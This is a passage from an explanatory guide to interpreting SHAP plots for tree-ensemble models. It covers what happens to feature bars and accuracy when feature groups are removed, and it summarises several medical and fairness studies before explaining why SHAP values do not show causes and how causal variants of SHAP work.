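| Temperature | 1.60 | 57% | deleted | |
| Pulse | 0.80 | 29% | 0.80 | 67% |
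| Age | 0.40 | 14% | 0.40 | 33% |

Pulse moves the predictions exactly as much as before. Its share has more than doubled only because the total has fallen from 2.80 to 1.20. Percentages can also hide real changes. If pulse and age had been proxies for temperature and their bars had doubled to 1.60 and 0.80, their shares would still be 67% and 33%.

It helps to report both the size of each input's bar and its share of the total, as *Identification of active sequences in HIV-1 molecular transmission networks using machine learning* does. In that paper's model, age at diagnosis has a bar of 0.375, or 36.4% of the total, and virus subtype has a bar of 0.277, or 26.9%. If age were removed and nothing else changed, subtype's share would rise to about 42%, but readers could see that its bar was still 0.277.

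Bosschieter and colleagues suggest dividing instead by the bar for all the features treated as a single group. Correlated features then don't inflate the total, but the total still changes when the analyst deletes a group. Bosschieter and colleagues also note that a group's bar can exceed this total when other features offset its effect.

Ranks have the same weakness as percentages. If the two leading features are removed, the third can move up to first place even if the length of its bar doesn't change.

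### Reading accuracy and bars together

The change in accuracy and the change in the remaining bars answer different questions, and each combination points to a different explanation.

| Accuracy on test rows | Remaining bars | Likely explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Some clearly longer | Other columns carry the same information | Delete those columns too and retrain |
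| Lower | About the same | No other column carries the group's information | Ask whether the information would exist when the model is used |
| About the same | About the same | The old model used the group without needing it, or barely used it | Look at the group's own bar in the old model |
| Lower | Some clearly shorter | The remaining columns worked in combination with the group | Look at SHAP interaction values in the old model |

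Most real cases are mixtures. In the earlier example, where pulse and temperature had a correlation of 0.8, deleting temperature more than doubled the bar for pulse but also removed 18% of the signal. Bars can also shrink because the deleted group had an opposite effect or because of the log-odds scale, so shorter bars alone aren't enough to establish an interaction.

If a group had a long bar, but retraining without it changes neither accuracy nor the other bars, the original model was probably using the group to fit noise. The registration number from the earlier example would behave this way.

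A small drop in performance after removing a group of inputs doesn't show how much the full model depends on them, because the drop is a difference between two models. In *Predicting treatment-related cardiovascular risks in breast cancer patients*, the AUROC fell from 0.790 to 0.777 when the researchers left out patients' history of heart disease. They concluded that the model "does not rely excessively" on that variable, but the drop doesn't show that.

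Adding columns can also shift SHAP credit between features without changing accuracy. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added up to 100 redundant proxies to each feature group in a malware dataset. With LightGBM, the original features lost about half of their SHAP credit to the proxies, but accuracy did not change. With XGBoost, some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, while a few briefly gained some.

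### Predicting the result without retraining

Retraining the model for each group takes a long time if there are hundreds of groups to test. Sharma and colleagues built REFRESH to narrow the search using a single trained model. REFRESH relies on the subtraction shortcut from the previous section, which gave accurate estimates only for whole groups of correlated features.

The quality of the estimates depended on how the researchers grouped the features. They linked features whose correlation exceeded a threshold, then used a clustering algorithm to find communities among the linked features. The largest gap between estimated and actual AUROC was much wider with very low thresholds than with high ones, but high thresholds produced more groups and so required more calculation. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best across their datasets.

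Even with good groups, subtraction only approximates retraining. For the 100 patients with correlated symptoms, the model retrained without Cough predicted 64 for everyone with a fever. Subtracting Cough's interventional SHAP value from the full model's prediction gives 56 for a patient with both symptoms and 36 for one with only a fever. Any model without a cough column would give these two patients the same prediction, but subtraction gives different results because Fever's SHAP value also depends on whether the patient has a cough.

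Sharma and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to decide which models to train. They trained 121 models on the loan data with different features added or removed, looking for ones that were fairer or more robust but about as accurate. On the COMPAS data, the fairest model they found used a single feature, the number of prior offences.

### Long group bars without much added accuracy

A group can have a long bar even if a retrained model does not need the group, as Bosschieter and colleagues found in medical data. They calculate a group's bar the same way as the signed sum for indicator columns.

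The first dataset covered 1,396 visits by 521 American adolescents, with 154 features in nine groups. The model predicted a measure of depressive symptoms with an AUROC of 0.874. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups had longer bars. The life events and trauma group had the longest, even though only five of its features were among the top 20. Its features largely overlap, so each one had a modest bar.

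Bosschieter and colleagues then trained models on the top group alone, the top two, and so on. The model trained on the top three groups did almost as well as the one trained on all nine, although the other six had substantial bars in the full model. They explain this by saying that those six groups overlap with the first three.

Their second dataset had 105,336 hip-replacement patients in Pennsylvania, of whom 0.3% died within 90 days. The model's AUROC was 0.76. The bar for a group of neighbourhood measures, such as household income and the percentage of people living alone, was about eight times as long as the bar for race, and longer than the bars for age and sex combined. These bars show how credit is divided among the inputs in the fitted model. The neighbourhood measures may partly stand in for race, so the bar for race could change if they were removed, but the researchers did not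 retrain the model without them.

### Three medical models before and after

Three studies from 2026 trained XGBoost with and without a named group of inputs and redrew the SHAP plot. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) predicted deaths in hospital from US records that represent 88,875 stays, and removed two administrative columns, do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care. *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,729 patients after surgery for bleeding in the skull, and removed the SOFA score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing.

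Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, used 26,554 European records of emergency visits for self-harm to predict whether each record mentions an earlier episode. They removed one categorical variable, the "proximal risk factor", which records circumstances such as a psychiatric condition.

| Study | AUROC with the group | AUROC without it | Features that moved up |
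|---|---|---|---|
| Alkam and colleagues | 0.887 | 0.811 | Respiratory failure and sepsis, to first and second |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.794 | 0.757 | Coma score, from eighth to first |
| Giustini and colleagues | 0.800 | 0.765 | Time of attendance and sex, into the top ten |

Alkam and colleagues saw the largest loss, and the AUROC understates it. Only 4.7% of the patients died, so they also reported the AUPRC, which reflects how many of the patients flagged by the model die. Random guessing would score about 0.047. The AUPRC fell by more than a third, from 0.324 to 0.206.

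The leading medical features kept nearly the same order. In the full model, respiratory failure, sepsis, kidney injury and age ranked below or between the two administrative columns. Without those columns, the same four features ranked highest, with age now ahead of kidney injury. They therefore moved up mostly because the two columns were gone. The stable order and the large loss in performance suggest that the two columns held information the other features lacked. But that information may come too late, because doctors often write such orders during the stay. Alkam and colleagues recommend the smaller model for the start of a stay and the full one for planning care later.

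In the study by Yu and colleagues, part of the SOFA score's role passed to the Glasgow Coma Scale, which the SOFA score uses to rate the nervous system. The two had a correlation of −0.53. After the SOFA score was removed, the coma score had the longest bar, and glucose, pneumonia, drugs that raise blood pressure, and white blood cell count stayed among the leading inputs. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on the 307 internal test patients, a statistically significant loss. It also fell in all three outside groups of 180 to 302 patients, by 0.009 to 0.024. None of these drops was significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

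The choice of group is a weakness of this comparison. The study defines sepsis as an infection with a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which is a good reason to check a model that uses the score. But the coma score and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure are both used to calculate SOFA, and both stayed in the model. Yu and colleagues also kept the 12 other inputs from a selection step that had included SOFA, so any proxies discarded in that step could not re-enter the model.

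Giustini and colleagues rightly used the same training, validation and test rows for both models. Eight of the ten leading features stayed the same after they removed a variable, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't depend critically on it. But two of the original ten were indicator columns of that variable, so at most eight could have stayed. Time of attendance and sex may have entered the list only because two places had opened. The 0.035 drop in AUROC is better evidence of how much the model depends on the variable.

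In the same study, the effect of removing an input also depended on the test rows. When the researchers removed the year of the visit, the AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.800 on randomly chosen test records but rose from 0.646 to 0.658 on countries left out of the training data. The year had helped the model recognise recording habits in particular countries, which was useful only for other records from those countries.

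A group of administrative inputs can also matter because the outcome comes from the same records. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues (2026) followed 13,519 men. Adding linked health-service data, such as care plans and diabetes prescriptions, to a model based on survey answers raised its AUROC by 0.05. They identified new cases of high blood pressure from prescription records, so the linked data may partly predict which men see doctors often enough to get a prescription.

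### Removing a protected attribute

Deleting race from the inputs often changes accuracy little because other columns carry much of the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as the reason deleting protected attributes doesn't make a model fair. Even columns with no obvious link to race can be proxies. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that XGBoost, trained to tell Black from White patients using only vital signs, reached an AUROC of 0.74. In a smaller set of patients matched exactly on age, it reached 0.78.

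In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, an XGBoost model predicted which children would be placed outside their homes. Its AUROC was 0.78 with race as an input and 0.76 without it. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it measures only what race adds to the model's performance beyond the other inputs.

An analyst who wants to remove the information as well as the column has to include the proxies in the group, which may lower accuracy further. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tests a compromise on US census data, where education was a proxy for one racial category. Deleting education lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting the column so that it carried less information about race avoided 51% to 89% of that loss, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

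Removing a group of inputs can make a large difference for some patients even when accuracy and the SHAP bars stay similar. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with and without race on 376,211 emergency visits. Their comparison uses only predictions, so it would also work for tree ensembles. They trained each version 50 times on the same split, started both versions from the same weights where possible, and fed them the same batches of patients. The AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. Race made only a modest contribution when they summed the SHAP values of its indicator columns, and the patient's main complaint ranked first in both SHAP plots.

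Yet adding race raised the predicted probability of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. It also reduced the share of admitted Black patients whom the model correctly flagged from 53.5% to 43.2%, and the share of admitted Hispanic patients from 48.9% to 38.9%. In a version of the data with equal numbers from each group, the shifts almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the race labels before making predictions, so the shifts came from the race column and not from differences between training runs.

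## Why a SHAP plot does not show causes

Interventional SHAP values describe cause and effect only within the model, where the input columns produce the score. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* makes this precise by treating a patient's real temperature and the number in the model's input as two separate variables. Calculating the values therefore requires no medical knowledge, but they explain only the score, which is "not a property of the external world".

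Changing a patient's recorded temperature from 39.5 to 37.0 lowers the model's risk score. Giving the patient a drug that lowers the temperature by the same amount may also slow the pulse, which changes another input, and may not treat the infection. The SHAP value for temperature can indicate the effect of lowering the patient's actual temperature only if the model has learned the real effect of temperature on the outcome and the other inputs stay the same when temperature changes. Confounders, mediators and suppressors are common reasons why these conditions fail.

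### Confounders

A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome. Age is a confounder in the earlier example, where a helpful medication looks harmful when the model has no age column. Patients who take more of the medication are mostly older, so the model predicts well by giving them higher scores, but a doctor who withdrew the medication to lower those scores would make the patients sicker.

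The SHAP project's own documentation includes an article that warns against causal readings. Its authors, who include Scott Lundberg, simulated a company that wants customers to renew a subscription. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, generated 10,000 customers with formulas of their own, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They then trained XGBoost on eight features to predict who would renew. The three longest SHAP bars would all mislead a manager who wanted more renewals:

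| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discount, lower prediction | Small increase | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Ad spending | More spending, higher prediction | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do raise renewal |
| Bugs reported | More reports, higher prediction | None | Customers who need the product more report more of the bugs they meet |

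A finance team can use the model's predictions to forecast revenue, because customers who report many bugs do renew more often. But another team that uses the SHAP plot to decide what to change could wrongly conclude that the engineers should add more bugs.

The model did capture the true effect of one feature, the state of the regional economy. In the simulation, the economy varies independently of every other variable, so its effect could not be confused with theirs.

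Both confounders for ad spending (monthly usage and time since the last upgrade) were among the model's eight features. XGBoost still used ad spending because that one column summarised much of the information in the other two. Double machine learning trains one model to predict ad spending from the other features and another to predict renewal from them. It then tests whether the unexplained parts of ad spending and renewal are related. Dillon and colleagues applied it to the same data and correctly found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85).

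The method fails for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect even after controlling for the seven other features, because the data does not record the confounder, how much a customer needs the product. To find the true effect, the company would have to offer discounts at random or use something close to random assignment, such as a revenue threshold that decides who qualifies.

### Mediators

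A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* uses the example of bike rentals, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects how many people rent a bike. If the season has no other effect on rentals, a model with both columns can ignore the season and use only the temperature. The season's bar is then 0 under interventional SHAP, even though the season is the reason that rentals fall every winter.

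Interventional SHAP draws the temperature from all the background days, including summer days, even when the season is known to be winter. The season's value therefore includes only direct effects and omits any effect that passes through the temperature.

Dillon and colleagues' simulation contains a milder case, in which sales calls raise renewals partly by leading to other interactions with the customer. The XGBoost model had a column for sales calls and another for interactions. Most of the shared effect went to the interactions column, so the SHAP values for sales calls understated their full effect on renewals. When the researchers trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

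### Suppressors

A suppressor improves predictions by explaining away part of another feature's value. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate it with a blood test for diabetes. The doctor has told the patient not to eat beforehand, but the patient has had breakfast. In their simulation, the blood glucose $G$ is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average), $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this formula, and knowing only what a patient ate says nothing about whether they have it.

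The picture changes once the glucose is known. For a patient with a glucose level of 135, the formula implies these probabilities of diabetes:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 30 | over 99% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 90 | about 2% |

A large breakfast is enough to explain a high glucose reading, so diabetes is less likely when a patient with high glucose has eaten one. A good model will correctly learn this. But in the SHAP plot, patients who ate a lot of carbohydrate have negative values for carbohydrate, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes. Martin and Haufe calculated conditional values, but interventional values have the same sign because the predicted probability falls as carbohydrate rises at every glucose level.

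If the patient eats 30 more units of carbohydrate, their glucose rises by 12, the two changes cancel in the model, and the predicted probability stays the same. The negative SHAP values come from combinations in which carbohydrate changes but glucose does not.

The mistake is easy to spot in the breakfast example, but other cases look more plausible. Martin and Haufe also simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises their risk of diabetes. When the features also included glucose and long-term average blood sugar, high BMI got negative Shapley values. BMI and diabetes both affect glucose, so a high BMI explains away some of a high glucose reading, as breakfast did.

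### Why retraining without a group is not an experiment

Deleting the glucose column and retraining changes the information available to the model, but every patient's glucose level and diagnosis stay the same. It therefore doesn't test what glucose does. An experiment would change something about the patients and then record what happened to them.

A feature's rise after a deletion is therefore weak evidence about causes. Removing ear temperature from a model can make the bar for forehead temperature grow from zero to the longest in the plot, although a forehead reading doesn't cause illness. Similarly, the coma score rose to first place in Yu and colleagues' second plot although nothing about the patients had changed.

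Deleting a column can bring a model closer to the true effects if the column is a mediator, as with the interactions, or further from them if it is a confounder, as with age. It is often impossible to tell from the data alone whether a column is a mediator or a confounder. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to keep a doubtful column, because controlling for a mediator hides or splits a real effect, while leaving out a confounder creates a false one.

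### What a zero means

The loss of accuracy after a deletion has a similar limit. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) compare several definitions of an unimportant feature and prove that a leave-one-out loss of 0 means only that the best model of the chosen type predicts equally well without the feature. The table applies five such definitions to features from the examples above. "Yes" means the feature is unimportant by that definition.

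| The feature is unimportant because… | Carbohydrate | Season | Bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's output never changes with it | No | Yes | No |
| on its own, it carries no information about the outcome | Yes | No | No |
| it adds no information to the other features | No | Yes | No |
| the best model predicts equally well without it | No | Yes | No |
| changing it in the world does not affect the outcome | Yes | No | Yes |

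Interventional SHAP measures how features affect the model's output, and for these three features the causal answer is the opposite. The definitions sometimes agree, as with the regional economy in the renewal simulation, which is important in all five senses.

Raskutti and colleagues show that the kind of cancellation that gave temperature a bar of 0 in an earlier example can also occur in causal Shapley values. If changing a feature never affects the model's expected output, its value is 0, but a value of 0 does not prove that the feature has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often such cancellation happens in practice.

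Scores that divide up a model's accuracy have the reverse problem. Suppose one feature affects a second, the second affects a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing, so its leave-one-out loss is 0. But SAGE also credits it for the accuracy it adds to sets of features that lack the third. In a simulation with such chains, SAGE gave the earlier features more importance than any other method in the comparison did. This is a mistake if the goal is to drop unnecessary columns, but not if the goal is to find causes, because the earlier features do affect the outcome.

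Random assignment removes much of this ambiguity. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a researcher assigns a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome.

### Causal versions of SHAP

Several methods build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* replaces the usual expected prediction with

$$f_x(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

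where "do" means that someone sets the features in $S$ to the patient's values and the other features respond as they would in the world. Setting the season changes the temperature, but setting the temperature leaves the season alone.

Suppose a model predicts 10 more rentals for each additional degree, and the average temperature is 11 °C over the year, 15 °C in autumn and 3 °C in winter. If an autumn day and a winter day both reach 13 °C, the model predicts 20 rentals above the average for each.

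| Method | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Causal Shapley values | +20 | 0 | −40 | +60 |
| Causal values, season always first | +40 | −20 | −80 | +100 |

Interventional SHAP gives the two days the same explanation, although 13 °C is mild for winter and cool for autumn. The causal values reflect this difference. The last row uses only the order in which causes come before their effects, so the season gets full credit for its influence on the temperature. According to *Causal Shapley Values*, the choice between the last two rows depends on the context.

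These numbers depend on an assumption about what causes what, which the data may be unable to confirm. *Causal Shapley Values* also considers a model that predicts hours of sleep, with obesity and sleep apnoea (a breathing disorder) as inputs, but uses only the apnoea column. If obesity and apnoea worsen each other, obesity gets part of the credit. If a genetic trait causes both, obesity gets none, because changing it would not change the apnoea. Both explanations can produce the same data and the same model, so only the causal graph, the diagram of what affects what, determines how much credit obesity gets.

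SHAP values computed from a causal graph largely restate the graph's assumptions as numbers. Any causal conclusion drawn from data without an experiment also depends on such assumptions, but publishing the graph at least lets colleagues dispute its arrows. Someone who reads an ordinary SHAP plot causally also assumes a graph, one with no confounders and no effects of one feature on another, but doesn't draw it. The dependence on a graph still weakens the case for using these values to find causes, because an analyst with a trustworthy graph can often estimate an effect directly, as with ad spending, without SHAP.

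Even with a correct causal graph, causal Shapley values measure effects on the model's prediction rather than on the outcome. Setting the number of reported bugs higher raises the predicted renewal, so the feature gets credit for an effect that doesn't occur in real customers. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in the breakfast example. When glucose is unknown, changing the carbohydrate hardly changes the expected prediction, because glucose changes with it. But once glucose is set, more carbohydrate still lowers the prediction, so the misleading negative values remain.

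#### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Their own method, cc-Shapley, defines the contribution of feature $X_j$ as

$$E\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)\bigr]-E\bigl[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)\bigr]$$

This formula uses the real outcome $Y$ instead of the model's output, and it intervenes only on the other features. If someone sets a patient's glucose artificially, its level no longer gives any information about breakfast or diabetes. There is then nothing for carbohydrate to explain away, so its value is 0. In the BMI simulation, cc-Shapley turned the misleading negative values positive.

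An analyst using this method needs the full causal graph, with no hidden confounders, and must fit two models for every feature and every set of other features. The values don't generally add up to the prediction minus the base value. They also don't describe any particular tree ensemble, so they can't show what a hospital's model relies on. The values aren't causal effects either. Glucose gets a large value because it is a symptom of diabetes, not a cause.

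#### Learning the graph from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to do without a causal graph drawn by an expert. Their method starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the link between two variables if they test as independent given some of the others. It then directs as many of the remaining links as it can and estimates how strongly each feature affects the outcome. It multiplies each feature's causal Shapley value by that feature's share of the total strength, then rescales the results so that they add up correctly.

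The search assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, but in the renewal example product need is hidden and does so. The tests may also fail to determine the direction of some arrows. The method fills in unknown features with linear regressions. Bucur (2025), a co-developer of causal Shapley values, lists other work that obtains a complete graph with the DirectLiNGAM algorithm. Martin and Haufe found that this algorithm worked without prior knowledge on simulated data, but they had generated the data with the linear relations and non-Gaussian noise that it requires.

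The weighting in Causal SHAP gives 0 to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily, so the plot would hide the reliance that a checker is looking for. The final rescaling can also reverse signs. Suppose a prediction is 10 points above the base value, two features contribute +30 and −20, and their shares of the causal strength are 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting gives +6 and −16, which sum to −10. To reach +10, the method multiplies both by −1, so the feature that raised the prediction ends up with −6 and the one that lowered it with +16.

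#### Causes of a single decision

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which SHAP can't identify the cause of a single decision. A bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If half of all applicants are men, half have good credit and the two are unrelated, SHAP gives her sex and her credit −1/8 each, although the bank never looked at her credit. A bank that checked credit first and sex second would make the same decisions for everyone, so no method that uses only the function from inputs to outputs can distinguish the two banks.

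Their alternative holds fixed the steps that didn't happen, such as the credit check Alice never had, and then varies the possible causes. It requires a complete probabilistic model of how the decision came about, not just a graph.

### Sentences about a bar

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three causal misstatements that it attributes to published applied papers. It doesn't name the papers, so the list shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

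The first causal reading of a SHAP plot is that a feature caused a prediction. This reading is the closest to the truth, but as the dispute over formal explainability showed, we can't determine from a SHAP value what the score would be without the feature.

A feature's SHAP value is its contribution to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, not the change that would follow from raising the feature by one unit. If a model adds 2 points per degree of temperature, a patient 3 degrees above the average has a SHAP value of +6 for temperature, but one more degree adds only 2 points. In a tree, one more degree may not cross any threshold and may add nothing.

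The third misstatement is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. In the renewal simulation, the bar for reported bugs was longer than the bar for the economy, although only the economy affected renewals.

The same survey proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that use such explanations. Authors should state, among other things, which output they explained, how they grouped the features, how they filled in the unknown ones and which known failures could affect their study. Causal misreading is one of the failures the survey covers.

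A sound description of a bar in a SHAP plot is about changes in the model's score. The words "driver", "impact" and "effect" are acceptable if they clearly refer to the prediction. A causal claim about the world needs separate evidence, either from an experiment or from an analysis that states its causal graph.

| What the plot shows | A report may say | A report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| The bar for discount is longer than the bar for the economy | "The discount moved this model's predictions more than the economy did, on average" | "Discounts matter more than the economy for keeping customers" |
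| Large discounts have negative SHAP values | "The model tends to predict fewer renewals among customers with large discounts" | "Discounts drive customers away" |
| High carbohydrate intake has negative SHAP values | "At the same glucose level, the model gives a lower risk to patients who ate more" | "A large breakfast protects against diabetes" |
| The bar for season is 0 | "Season did not move the predictions of this model, which also had the temperature" | "Season has no effect on bike rentals" |
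| The bar for forehead temperature grows after the deletion of ear temperature | "The new model relies more on forehead temperature" | "Forehead temperature was the real cause" |
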